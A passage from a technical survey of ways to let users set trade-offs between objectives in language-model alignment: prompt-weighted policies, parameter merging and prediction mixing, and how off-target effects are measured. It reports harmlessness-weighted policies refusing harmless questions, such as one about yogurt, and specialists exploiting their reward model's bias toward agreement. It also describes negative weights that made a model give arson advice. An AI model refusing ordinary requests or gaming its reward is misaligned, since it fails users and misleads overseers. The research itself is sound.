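A Dirichlet distribution generates lists of non-negative weights that sum to one, and its parameters α control which lists are common. At each step, the method tries eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution and shifts α towards the weights where the policy does worst. It then draws weights for 64 prompts from the new distribution and updates the policy by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum.

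On BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful requests, the resulting policy had a hypervolume of 10.6 for harmlessness and helpfulness, averaged over five runs. The next-best method, which merges specialist models, had 9.5, and Rewards-in-Context had 6.6. The policy's lowest weighted reward across the settings was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the merging method. Training took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for a separate policy for each of eleven settings. On summarisation, with objectives for summary quality and faithfulness, the new method's lead in hypervolume was far smaller than the variation between runs.

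One of the examples shows how answers can change along such a front. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the policy lists deer, ducks and other game when all the weight is on helpfulness. At equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer.

Lee and colleagues tested three objectives together on BeaverTails with 13 settings and plotted the scores to show that their policy covered more of the space than the competing policies. They did not report how much an objective's score changed while its own weight stayed the same.

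The choice of objectives also affects how responsive a setting appears. Harmlessness and helpfulness scores had a rank correlation of −0.66 on the starting model's BeaverTails responses. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation between scores of equal variance and set β = 1, the covariance formula implies that moving 0.1 of weight from helpfulness to harmlessness raises harmlessness by about 0.17 and lowers helpfulness by the same amount. That is more than ten times the change in the earlier example with positively correlated scores. About 0.07 of the gain in harmlessness comes from lowering the helpfulness weight.

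Weights can fail to isolate an attribute even when scores are nearly independent. Lee and colleagues found this in summarisation, using a different reward model for summary quality whose scores had a rank correlation of −0.19 with faithfulness. Their policy gave nearly identical responses at every setting, and even separately trained policies spread out only slightly, possibly because training had already found summaries that score highly on both objectives, leaving little variance for either weight to act on.

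The wording of the prompt can add its own side effects. The description of helpfulness specifies a thorough, detailed response, while the description of humour begins "keep it brief and casual", so moving weight from helpfulness to humour also requests a shorter response. According to Lee and colleagues, the humour classifier used as the reward also gives higher scores to short replies. Users therefore have no setting for a long, funny answer.

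Writing the weights in plain words does have an advantage, because the policy may generalise to attributes it was not trained on. A policy trained only on harmlessness and helpfulness could follow weights for humour and helpfulness when the prompt named those instead, and it covered most of the range of trade-offs. Given the same prompts, the starting model covered a range four to five times smaller. Training on weights for one pair of attributes had apparently taught the policy to act on stated percentages in general.

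### Refusing to discuss yogurt

Lee and colleagues got the most informative result about off-target effects by rescoring the responses that every method had produced for harmlessness with helpfulness, using reward models not used in training. Their own policy still scored highest. But on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of ordinary and harmful requests, the new scores revealed a problem that all the methods shared.

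When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model gave these refusals high scores, so by the training scores, a policy that refused more often was becoming more harmless, as the user had asked. The new harmlessness model gave them low scores, and by the new scores, both harmlessness and helpfulness got worse in the half of the range where harmlessness had more weight.

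So even the sign of a diagonal entry in the response matrix can depend on the scorer and on the prompts. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, where the requests really are harmful and a refusal is usually the right response.

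## Combining specialist models: rewarded soups and mixed predictions

A policy that reads attribute weights from the prompt serves every user with one set of parameters. Another approach is to train a specialist model for each attribute, then combine the specialists' parameters or predictions to match the balance a user requests. Both methods let users control the balance, but the result also reflects whatever else each specialist's training changed.

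### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) introduced the parameter version in *Rewarded soups*. They start from a shared model with parameters θ₀ and run reward optimisation once for each reward, which produces specialists with parameters θ₁, …, θ_N. The user's model is

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_N θ_N,

where the merge coefficients λ_i are never negative and sum to one. If some parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness specialist and 0.10 in the brevity specialist, coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25 set it to 0.25. The merged model costs no more to run than a single specialist. To choose λ, a developer tries various combinations on validation prompts and keeps the one that scores best on the user's own reward, with no further training.

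Training a separate policy on each weighted sum of the rewards takes more compute. Eleven weightings of two rewards would take eleven training runs, while a soup takes two.

Neural networks are far from linear, so the average of two good sets of parameters could easily be useless. Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses about why it usually isn't. Linear mode connectivity says that for every reward R_k,

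R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i).

The right-hand side is the average reward from picking a specialist at random for each prompt, with probabilities λ_i, so a merged model has to do at least this well on every reward. The other hypothesis, Pareto optimality, is that the merged models cover the whole Pareto front. If so, then for any weighted sum of the rewards, some λ, not necessarily equal to the weights, gives the best policy that training could have reached.

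Rame and colleagues show that both hypotheses approximately hold in a simplified case where each reward falls off quadratically as the parameters move away from its specialist's. Each reward is then concave, which guarantees connectivity. For Pareto optimality, they also assume that the rewards' Hessians are co-diagonalisable. A Hessian describes how sharply a reward curves in each direction of parameter space, and two Hessians are co-diagonalisable if they share the same principal axes. The best merge coefficient can differ between axes, but a soup uses one coefficient for all of them, so it generally falls slightly short of Pareto optimality.

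The shortfall depends on K, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures along any axis. Suppose each specialist would lose the same amount Δ of its own reward by switching to the other's parameters. For a user who puts weight w on one reward and 1 − w on the other, the best soup falls short of the optimum by at most

Δ · w²(1 − w)²(K − 1)² / (w(1 − w)(K − 1)² + K).

At equal weights, this is about 3% of Δ if K = 2 and 17% if K = 10. If the curvatures are identical, the shortfall is zero.

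A quadratic approximation is reasonable only while the parameters stay close together, so the specialists need to start from the same parameters. Rame and colleagues doubled the training length in two of their tasks, and the soups still worked. They expect worse results when rewards conflict strongly, because the specialists then end up further apart and their curvatures differ more. In an image-generation test, results got worse when they added a reward inversely correlated with image quality.

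### Soups compared with separately trained models

For the language tests, Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained two specialists for each of five tasks: news summaries, summaries of Reddit posts, technical questions, film reviews and a general assistant. In another assistant test, they merged four specialists in equal shares.

For both kinds of summary, one reward model measured completeness and the other measured faithfulness to the source. The reward models for the remaining tasks all measured whether a response was adequate in general, and differed mainly in architecture and training. These include the four in the larger assistant test, so that test shows that four networks can be merged without harm, but not that a user can balance four different qualities.

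In every task with two rewards, the merged models scored above the straight line between the two specialists, as linear mode connectivity requires. For the summaries, Rame and colleagues also trained separate models across a range of weights and compared hypervolumes. Their version measures the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike the hypervolumes in the previous section. Soups had 0.367 on news summaries, compared with 0.340 for separately trained models, and 1.176 on Reddit summaries, compared with 1.186. Soups therefore did slightly worse on news and about equally well on Reddit, with far less training.

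When the fronts match, the two methods reach similar pairs of average rewards, but their policies could still differ in any behaviour that neither reward model measures. For example, one policy might earn a high faithfulness score by reporting an article's claims accurately, and another by leaving most of them out.

One published series of summaries gives some reason to worry that a model can easily avoid mistakes by writing less. Rame and colleagues merged their summarisation specialists in eleven proportions and had each model summarise an article about vigilantes in Malawi who killed people they suspected of being vampires. The completeness specialist wrote 24 words and hit the length limit mid-sentence. The faithfulness specialist wrote nine words, which mentioned violence, panic and death but not vampires. A user who moved the coefficient towards faithfulness would have lost most of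 the story.

The summaries from the models in between also mentioned arrests, which neither specialist's summary did. With faithfulness coefficients from 0.5 to 0.8, the mobs "arrested" suspected vampires. At 0.9, the authorities arrested suspected vigilantes, which seems more likely. This is only one article, but a plot of the two average rewards would not show changes of this kind.

Rame and colleagues used perplexity and a news-quality classifier to check whether merging damaged the quality of the news summaries. They report that the merged models' scores on these measures also fell between those of the specialist models. This is reassuring about quality, but it also means λ changed properties that neither reward was meant to control.

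### Why a merge coefficient is not a reward weight

In the simplest quadratic case, where reward i falls by η_i times the squared distance from θ_i, the best coefficients for a user with attribute weights w_i are

λ_i = w_i η_i / Σ_j w_j η_j.

The best coefficients λ equal the user's weights only if every reward has the same curvature. If η₁ is four times η₂, a user who weights the rewards equally needs coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2. Recording a score out of 100 instead of out of 4 also multiplies that reward's curvature by 25 but, in this simple case, leaves its specialist unchanged. If two rewards had equal curvature before one was rescaled this way, equal weights would now require coefficients of 0.96 and 0.04. Rame and colleagues found that setting λ equal to the weights was close to optimal in an image-captioning test. This is a useful rule of thumb for rewards on similar scales, but it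 isn't guaranteed to work.

A more basic difference is that an attribute weight multiplies a score, while a merge coefficient multiplies a parameter change, τ_i = θ_i − θ₀, which contains everything that training run i altered. If the helpfulness specialist learned to write longer responses, adopt a warmer tone and exploit its reward model's bias toward agreement, τ_i includes all of these changes, along with side effects of the training prompts, the optimiser and the random seed.

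For small changes, we can work out the effect on any trait. Let T(θ) be the average of some measured behaviour, such as the share of false claims that a model accepts, and let g be its gradient at θ₀. Since the coefficients sum to one, θ(λ) = θ₀ + Σ λ_i τ_i, so

T(θ(λ)) ≈ T(θ₀) + Σ λ_i (g · τ_i).

Each g · τ_i is the entry for specialist i in this trait's row of the response matrix. Moving a share δ from specialist j to specialist i changes the trait by about δ · g · (τ_i − τ_j). The off-target effect vanishes if neither training run affected the trait or if both affected it equally.

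Parameter changes at right angles to each other can still affect the same trait, although Rame and colleagues pass on a suggestion that being at right angles reduces interference between merged models. With two parameters and g = (1, 1), the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and each raises the trait by one.

To the same approximation, g · τ_i is the difference between specialist i's trait and the starting model's. A merged model's trait should therefore be the weighted average of its specialists' traits, so we can predict the off-target effects of merging by measuring the specialists.

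### Off-target effects with three specialists

We can test this prediction against published results. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three specialists from the same Llama-2-7B model and scored the specialists and their merges on all three rewards. The table lists the coefficients in the order helpfulness, harmlessness, humour.

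| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| Merge (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Merge (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Merge (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.34 | −0.55 | 0.05 |

All three merges have a humour coefficient of 0.2, yet the humour score falls from 0.56 to 0.05 as weight moves from harmlessness to helpfulness. The weighted average predicts a fall of 0.42, but the actual fall is 0.51. Similarly, when the harmlessness coefficient stays at 0.2, moving 0.4 of weight from humour to helpfulness lowers the harmlessness score from 0.32 to −0.55, a drop of nearly a third of the distance between the most and least harmless specialists.

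The prediction gets the direction and rough size of these effects right. The merges were also more helpful than the weighted average in most cases, but less harmless and less funny. At equal coefficients, the merge's three scores averaged 0.39. Picking a specialist at random for each prompt would have given 0.41, so linear mode connectivity narrowly failed in this experiment.

The approximation did worse in a test with HelpSteer. Shi and colleagues trained specialists for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, deliberately stopping early, and merged them in equal shares. With the usual KL penalty, the specialists' verbosity scores ranged from 44.43 to 44.90 out of 100, but the merged model scored 41.93. It also scored lower on complexity than every specialist. With three alternative penalties in place of KL divergence, the merged model again scored below every specialist on complexity or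 verbosity. Averaging reduces each specialist's distinctive changes to a third of their strength, which may have been too weak to have much effect.

Shi and colleagues also prove that, with the ordinary KL penalty, there are networks and rewards for which no average of the specialists' parameters gives the best policy for a weighted reward.

Shi and colleagues illustrated how this can happen in an experiment with two small specialist models. They reversed the signs of the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one model. An attention layer compares pieces of text by multiplying numbers from these two matrices, so reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged and the model behaves exactly as before. However, its merges with the other specialist became noticeably worse. In an equal merge, the altered matrices would largely cancel out the other specialist's. Ordinary fine-tuning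 from a shared start wouldn't flip these signs, so the failure is artificial, but it shows that the result of a merge depends on how the specialists store a behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

### Mixing predictions

Shi and colleagues' own method, multi-objective decoding, leaves the parameters alone and combines the probabilities that the specialists assign to text. The ideal version gives each response a probability of

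π_mix(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · π_N(y|x)^w_N.

If a response has probability 0.08 under one specialist and 0.02 under another, equal weights give it √(0.08 × 0.02) = 0.04 before rescaling. A response with near-zero probability under any one specialist stays improbable in the mixture.

With the right specialists, this is exactly the optimal policy for the weighted reward. Each specialist that is optimal for its own reward has the form π_i ∝ π_ref · exp(r_i/β). Substituting this into the product gives

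π_mix ∝ π_ref^(w₁ + … + w_N) · exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_N r_N)/β).

When the weights sum to one, the first factor is π_ref and the result is the policy π_w from the theory section. Unlike merge coefficients, the w_i are then true attribute weights.

The derivation assumes that every specialist has reached its optimum, with the same reference policy, the same β and a KL divergence penalty. If the specialists used different values of β, reward i would enter as w_i r_i/β_i, so halving one specialist's β would double its reward's effective weight. Shi and colleagues derive corresponding formulas for several other penalties.

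The mixture's loss is also bounded when the specialists are not quite optimal. If every specialist's log-probability for every response is within L of the optimal value, and C limits how far the specialists and the true optima are from the reference policy, then the mixture falls short of the best achievable objective by at most 2e^C · L. The bound is hard to use for long responses because L must cover the total error over the whole response. An error of 0.01 per token, all in the same direction, adds up to 2 over 200 tokens.

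Even perfect mixing would not isolate an attribute, because it would reproduce the optimal policy for a weighted reward, including every off-target effect that the covariance formula predicts. It would also reproduce the reward models' flaws, since the specialists are optimal for the scores those models give, errors included.

### One token at a time

Calculating the product for every possible response is infeasible, so Shi and colleagues apply it one token at a time. At each step, the method raises each specialist's next-token probabilities to the power of that specialist's weight, multiplies the results across specialists, and adds the token with the highest product to the response.

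Token-by-token mixing ignores how well the specialists will agree later. Suppose that two specialists both begin half of their responses with a plan and half with a question. The helpfulness specialist's plans are long 90% of the time, and the brevity specialist's are short 90% of the time, but both always ask the same question. Token-by-token mixing at equal weights gives the two openings 50% each. The exact mixture combines the probabilities of whole responses, so long and short plans each get 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.15 and the question gets 0.5. After rescaling, plans have only 37.5% of the probability. The exact mixture makes an opening less likely if it leads to disagreement, which a method that uses only next-token probabilities can't do.

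Always taking the top token also departs from π_w, which is a distribution over responses. If the mixture assigns probability 0.51 to accepting a user's false claim at the deciding token, the method's response accepts the claim every time. A small change in the weights can then switch the answer completely or have no effect. Shi and colleagues justify looking for a single response by proving that, among responses that reach a certain weighted reward, the one that maximises their combined formula is the most probable under the reference policy. Token-by-token search may not find that response, and they acknowledge that it may reduce performance.

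For small parameter changes, merging and token-by-token mixing give nearly the same result. Rame and colleagues show that averaging the parameters of similar networks approximately averages their outputs. In a language model, these outputs are the scores that determine next-token probabilities, and averaging them is equivalent to raising each specialist's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. According to Shi and colleagues, the two methods coincide exactly if the specialists differ only in a final linear layer.

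Mixing predictions requires running every specialist for every token, so using three specialists takes about three times as much compute as using a merged model. The specialists must divide text into the same tokens, but they can differ in size and architecture.

### What mixing gained and what it still changed

In the experiment with three Llama-2-7B specialists, mixing predictions with equal weights gave an average score of 0.44, while merging parameters gave 0.39. Shi and colleagues describe this as a 12.8% improvement. Merging did better at three of the ten settings, including both that gave helpfulness most of the weight. Separately trained policies balanced harmlessness and humour better than mixing did.

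The off-target effects remained. With the humour weight fixed at 0.2, moving 0.4 of the weight from harmlessness to helpfulness lowered the humour score from 0.67 to 0.36. With the harmlessness weight fixed at 0.2, moving the same amount from humour to helpfulness lowered the harmlessness score from 0.48 to −0.26. Both drops were smaller than those with merged parameters.

A mixture can also inherit a specialist's habits. When asked what two-factor authentication is and how it helps people stay safe online, the humour specialist asked what the user meant by the term. An equal mixture with the helpfulness specialist explained the term properly, then asked what kind of account the user wanted to protect. The reply contained no joke, so in this example the humour specialist seems to have contributed a question but no humour.

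Mixing predictions also allows negative weights. Shi and colleagues trained a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist from Alpaca-7B. The harmlessness score was −8.26 with the helpfulness specialist alone and −14.88 with weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness. When asked how to burn down a house, the mixture gave enthusiastic advice. Merging the specialists with the same weights produced one word repeatedly. Subtracting the harmlessness specialist's predictions therefore produced harmful behaviour without any training on harmful responses. A service that let users enter arbitrary weights would let them do this too.

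In another test, Shi and colleagues combined three finished models for safety, general quality and programming. The optimality proof doesn't apply here because the models had different training histories. With nearly equal weights, the mixture solved 21.95% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, fewer than any of the three models alone (26.2%, 27.4% and 41.68%). On a set of difficult reasoning problems it scored 55.74, above the best single model's 49.4. Giving the programming model 75% of the weight raised the programming score to 45.12%. A weighted average of the individual models' results would have predicted the mixture's results poorly.

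### Personalized Soups and Bone Soups

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) used merging to combine preferences that could conflict. They trained six specialists from Tulu-7B, one for each option in three pairs: writing for a primary-school pupil or a PhD student, being concise or informative, and being friendly or unfriendly. A user picked one option from each pair, which gave eight possible combinations, and the method merged the three matching specialists.

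Jang and colleagues compared the merged models with a single policy trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences given in its prompt. On 50 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 53.04% of the comparisons that had a winner, but human judges preferred them in only 43.79%. Each comparison added up wins and losses across the three preferences, so a merged model could win overall while doing worse on one of them.

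GPT-4 also judged which response was better overall, an off-target measure because no specialist had trained for it. The merged models did about as well as the original Tulu-7B, while ordinary RLHF did best. Merging seems to have preserved general helpfulness, but such a broad measure could hide changes in particular traits. Merging also made it easy to add preferences. To add two new styles, sassy and sarcastic, Jang and colleagues trained just two more specialists, whereas the prompted policy needed retraining on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the merged models 59.06% of the time.

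Later work tries to choose better models to merge. Rame and colleagues had already found that adding a model trained on the equal average of two rewards improved a captioning soup, which suggests that the original specialists were too far apart. According to Lee and colleagues, *Bone Soups* (2025) trains each specialist on an uneven mixture of rewards from the start and corrects for the imbalance when it sets the merge coefficients.

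For example, suppose one specialist was trained on attribute weights (0.8, 0.2) and the other on (0.2, 0.8). Matching a user's weights of (0.7, 0.3) takes merging coefficients of about 0.83 and 0.17. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) would need about 1.17 and −0.17, so a merge can extrapolate to weights outside the range between the two specialists.

*Bone Soups* reports that, on Reddit summaries, merging specialists trained on mixtures of rewards clearly beat both rewarded soups and mixed predictions in the trade-off between faithfulness and a preference score. Rewards-in-Context had a better hypervolume, but it was hard to control and produced only six points on the Pareto front. Merging better specialists brings the scores closer to the front, but their parameter changes still include effects other than the intended ones. Training specialists on mixtures also makes it harder to tell which reward a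 coefficient represents.

Lee and colleagues object to combining models because it produces intermediate trade-offs by a rule, without ever optimising them in training. Their prompted policy, which beat merging on BeaverTails, also trained in less than half the time of the fastest competing method. A separate specialist can still help its developer find side effects, because the developer can measure how it differs from the starting model before merging it.

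## Measuring effects on attributes that were not adjusted

Comparing a specialist model with its starting model shows what one training run changed. A user of an adjustable model needs to know, more specifically, which behaviours change when they adjust one setting, and by how much. The experiment to test this is easy to describe, but it is hard to find a measure of each attribute that the other attributes don't affect.

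### A test of isolation

Suppose a team wants to know what the correctness setting does in a model that also has settings for helpfulness and brevity.

1. Fix the prompts and the sampling procedure. If sycophancy is one of the behaviours of interest, some prompts must contain a user's mistake.
2. Choose at least five values of the correctness setting and hold the other settings constant. If the settings must sum to one, decide in advance which other setting gives way, then repeat the sweep with a different one giving way.
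3. Score every attribute at every value, using measures that played no part in training. Add some traits that the reward never scored, such as accepting false claims.
4. Repeat everything with several training seeds, the random starting numbers that make one training run differ from another.
5. For each behaviour, estimate the change per unit of the setting, with an interval. These estimates fill one column of the response matrix, and sweeps of the other settings fill the rest.
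6. Record the length of the responses at every value, and check whether each effect remains among responses of similar length.

Testing only two values of the adjusted weight is not enough, because a behaviour can rise and then fall between them, as harmlessness and humour did under Rewards-in-Context.

To establish isolation, the team has to state the largest off-target change it would tolerate and check that the whole interval lies inside that limit. An interval that contains zero isn't enough, since a small experiment can produce one even when the attribute has changed. The check can take a lot of data. If a model accepts 30% of false claims and the team collects 400 independent responses at each of two settings, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±6.4 percentage points, much wider than the 1.5-point change predicted in the theory section's example. Narrowing the interval to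 ±1 point takes about 16,000 responses per setting, or somewhat fewer if both settings use the same prompts.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained models to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, one for each helpfulness weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The helpfulness score rose from −2.24 at the lowest weight to 8.48 at the highest, but it dropped from 4.47 to 3.54 between weights of 0.6 and 0.7, and from 5.80 to 4.75 between 0.8 and 0.9. Several seeds per weight are needed because, with a single run, we can't tell whether the change in weight or random variation between runs caused these drops.

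Length needs a separate check because it affects many other scores. But an effect that disappears among responses of equal length can still be real, for example if responses get shorter because they leave out corrections of users' mistakes.

None of the published tests of SteerLM, directional preference alignment and rewarded soups follows this procedure in full. A brief search found no later studies that do, which is only weak evidence that none exist. HelpSteer's label-removal table compares retrained models instead of settings. The merges by Shi and colleagues come closer because they include a third attribute whose coefficient stays fixed, but they are scored with the reward models used in training.

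### What a Pareto front leaves out

Most of these studies instead plot a Pareto front, usually for two scores from the reward. Such a plot leaves out effects on all other attributes, and it may not show which weights produced which results. If the weights were shuffled among the points, so that a correctness weight of 0.2 produced the most correct responses and 0.9 the least correct, the front would look the same.

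Any setting that moves the policy along a Pareto front must change both plotted attributes, so even for these two, a good front is not evidence that one can be adjusted without changing the other.

Tsoi and Dönmez published response lengths as well as scores. In their models for helpfulness and complexity, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.1 to 0.8 moved helpfulness from 0.626 to 0.653 and complexity from 0.455 to 0.440, while the average response shrank from 544 words to 371. A plot of the two scores would place these points close together and would not show the change in length.

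### When the judge mixes up attributes

Many studies use a language model as the judge, and a judge asked about correctness may be influenced by how helpful the response seems. Let A_ik be the amount by which the judge's score for attribute i rises when attribute k really improves by one point. If these effects are linear, the experiment produces

M_measured = A · M_true.

Suppose the judge's correctness score changes by 0.3 points for each one-point change in helpfulness, in addition to any real change in correctness. If a setting raises helpfulness by one point and leaves correctness alone, the correctness score rises by 0.3 points, showing a false off-target effect. If the setting actually lowers correctness by 0.3 points, the score doesn't change.

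*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) introduced CorrGap, a measure for detecting this kind of dependence. It requires texts that people have already rated on several dimensions. For example, people might rate two news summaries 3 for relevance, but rate one as middling in fluency, coherence and factual consistency and the other as excellent in all three. A judge that lets fluency influence its relevance score should rate the second summary's relevance less accurately.

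To calculate CorrGap for relevance, Li and Chaturvedi convert the human scores to percentiles and find the gap between each text's relevance percentile and the average of its other percentiles. Among texts with the same human relevance score, the half with the larger gaps go into a mismatched group and the rest into a matched group. Then

CorrGap = |corr_matched − corr_mismatched|,

where each term is the correlation between the judge's relevance scores and the human ones in that group. Splitting within each score level gives the two groups nearly the same distribution of relevance scores. Otherwise, one group might have a lower correlation merely because its scores covered a narrower range. To test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, they reshuffle the texts between the groups 1,000 times.

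One check of CorrGap used FactScore, a method that breaks a summary into small claims and counts how many the source supports. Fluency and coherence can have little effect on that count. Across three underlying models, FactScore's CorrGap was between 0.05 and 0.06 and not statistically significant. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before scoring consistency had significant gaps of 0.12 to 0.22.

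In another check, Li and Chaturvedi added errors to human scores. CorrGap usually detected errors that depended on the other dimensions and found no significant dependence when the errors were random. However, the average p-value for random errors was about 24%, while a well-calibrated test should average 50%, so CorrGap may flag dependence somewhat too readily.

Across four kinds of text, every combination of the ten judge models and three prompting methods had a significant gap on at least one dimension. In every significant case, the judge did worse on the mismatched texts. The best judge overall, GPT-5.4-mini, had an average CorrGap of 0.15, and its gaps on news summaries were significant for all four dimensions. Larger models agreed better with people but did not always have smaller gaps.

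Telling the judge to ignore the other dimensions made little difference, as these averages over the four kinds of text show:

| Judge model | Ordinary judging | Told to ignore other dimensions | All dimensions scored at once | DimCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.164 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.152 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.205 | 0.139 |

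Li and Chaturvedi's own remedy, DimCheck, deletes evidence that belongs to other dimensions from the judge's written reasoning, then has the judge score the text again. Agreement with human scores stayed about the same, but most of the gap remained.

CorrGap also assumes that the human ratings are independent. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed about equally well in both groups and concluded that the raters were probably not mixing up the dimensions. But raters who share a halo effect would also agree. CorrGap would then understate the problem, because a judge with the same bias would look accurate.

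A team can use CorrGap to reject a bad judge before running a sweep, but can't use it to correct the sweep's results, since it doesn't estimate the entries of A. Where possible, a narrow measure for each attribute is safer, such as a word count for length, a known answer for correctness, or a check of whether the response names Canberra.

### Predicting which objectives conflict

A full sweep takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which attributes will interfere with one another. Tsoi and Dönmez tested two low-compute predictors of whether training can improve a pair of attributes together.

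They used MODPO, a 2024 extension of direct preference optimisation that trains a separate model for each weight. It learns from pairs in which one response is more helpful, and minimises −log σ(z), with

z = (β·d − (1 − w)·m) / w.

Here w is the weight on helpfulness, and d is the increase in the log-probability of the more helpful response during training, minus the increase for the less helpful one. The margin m is how much higher a reward model scores the more helpful response on the other attribute. When m is positive, d has to be larger to reach the same loss, so training favours a response more strongly if it wins on both attributes.

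One predictor is the conflict rate, the share of training pairs in which each response is better on one of the two attributes. The other is the correlation between the two attributes' scores. To measure it, the researchers generate one response to each test prompt with the reference policy and score it on both attributes with ArmoRM. A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that both attributes can improve together.

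Tsoi and Dönmez tested four attributes from HelpSteer, which has human ratings, and three from UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 ratings. They paired each attribute with helpfulness and tested verbosity in both directions. They trained Llama-2-7B on HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B on UltraFeedback, then compared each model with its reference policy on 400 prompts.

| Attribute paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
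|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.981 | 0.027 | all five |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.911 | 0.067 | all five |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.095 | 0.202 | two of five |
| HelpSteer: more verbosity | −0.162 | 0.226 | one of six |
| HelpSteer: less verbosity | 0.162 | 0.774 | none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.854 | 0.181 | none |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.879 | 0.164 | none |
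| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.810 | 0.192 | none |

The predictors worked well for HelpSteer. The result for complexity is less clear than it looks in the table, because average helpfulness rose slightly at all five weights. The researchers apparently counted only gains that were large relative to the uncertainty.

For UltraFeedback, the predictors failed on all three pairs. Every model scored lower than its reference policy on the second attribute, despite the high correlations. The responses also became very long and repetitive, averaging up to 972 words, compared with 234 for the reference policy.

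Tsoi and Dönmez therefore generated the responses again from the same models, with a penalty on repetition. Average length roughly halved. HelpSteer scores barely changed, but UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on both attributes. On average, the honesty and instruction-following models now beat the reference policy on both attributes at every weight. The truthfulness models still fell short on truthfulness, scoring 0.543 to 0.574 against the reference policy's 0.595. Much of the apparent conflict thus came from how the models generated text, although the penalty may also have changed what the responses said.

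The correlation also uses only one response per prompt, so it can't capture the covariance within prompts that determines a weight's effect. The study used one seed per model, and ArmoRM's training data included both datasets.

Retraining the second attribute's reward model on selected pairs showed that the conflict rate affects the outcome but doesn't fully determine it. With only conflicting pairs and a helpfulness weight of 0.2, instruction-following rose from 0.509 to 0.522 while helpfulness stayed at about 0.43. With only agreeing pairs, helpfulness rose to 0.458 and instruction-following fell to 0.486. The two sets of pairs also differed in size and content, which could explain part of the difference in results.

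The attribute pairs that look most compatible are the hardest to adjust in isolation. When the helpfulness weight fell from 0.8 to 0.1 and the correctness weight rose by the same amount, the correctness score rose from 0.674 to 0.706, but the helpfulness score also rose, from 0.668 to 0.702. With the repetition penalty, both gains shrank to about 0.01. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that letting users choose between such closely related attributes would give them a false choice.

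They also tested whether existing models could substitute for models trained at intermediate weights. On helpfulness and harmlessness, merging the two nearest models gave scores that differed from a directly trained model's by 1.14 points on average, compared with 1.69 for the single nearest model. Each merged model scored between its two neighbours, so merging couldn't reproduce the drops at 0.7 and 0.9. If those drops were due to chance in training, the merged models may represent the weights better than the directly trained ones.

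### Evidence from steering internal activations

Researchers have measured off-target effects more thoroughly for activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden state during generation and uses no attribute weight, label or merge coefficient. A typical vector is the average difference between the hidden states for texts that show a trait and texts that don't. Because the intervention is different, these results can't fill in the response matrix for a SteerLM label or a soup, but they show how to measure such effects and where they tend to appear.

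Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters along two axes from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The models chose between two actions in 300 everyday dilemmas, and the probabilities of the two choices gave each model a position on both axes. The entanglement ratio is

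E = |change along the other axis| / |change along the intended axis|,

or |M_ij| / |M_jj| in the notation of the response matrix. Perfect isolation gives zero. With simple vector steering, the ratio ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. When the prompt also described a person from the target country, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.74, with most of the improvement in one model.

Some of this overlap also exists among people, since countries' positions on the two axes correlate at 0.474. If the axes had equal spread, a one-unit move along the first would predict a move of about 0.47 along the second, so the values seem more tightly linked in the models than in the survey. This comparison is rough because the two calculations use different scales. The simple vectors also lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 2 to 4 percentage points, which the entanglement ratio doesn't measure.

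*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader set of tests, covering five steering methods and 18 datasets. Off-target changes were largest in social behaviours, including sycophancy, and in moral and political judgement. Reasoning scores moved by less than two percentage points. Steering against hallucination moved political views left in one model and right in another. Siu and colleagues do not claim to know what causes these patterns. A reasoning benchmark would therefore probably be a poor choice as the only off-target measure when testing an adjustable model.

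Stronger steering can cause larger changes in attributes that were not adjusted. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Steering more internal features towards positive sentiment had a larger effect on sentiment, but it also changed topic and style more.

### Correcting for overlapping directions

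If two steering vectors point in similar directions, adding one also adds some of the other. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, correct for this with the matrix G of similarities between the vectors. To achieve the emphasis w that a user requests, they apply

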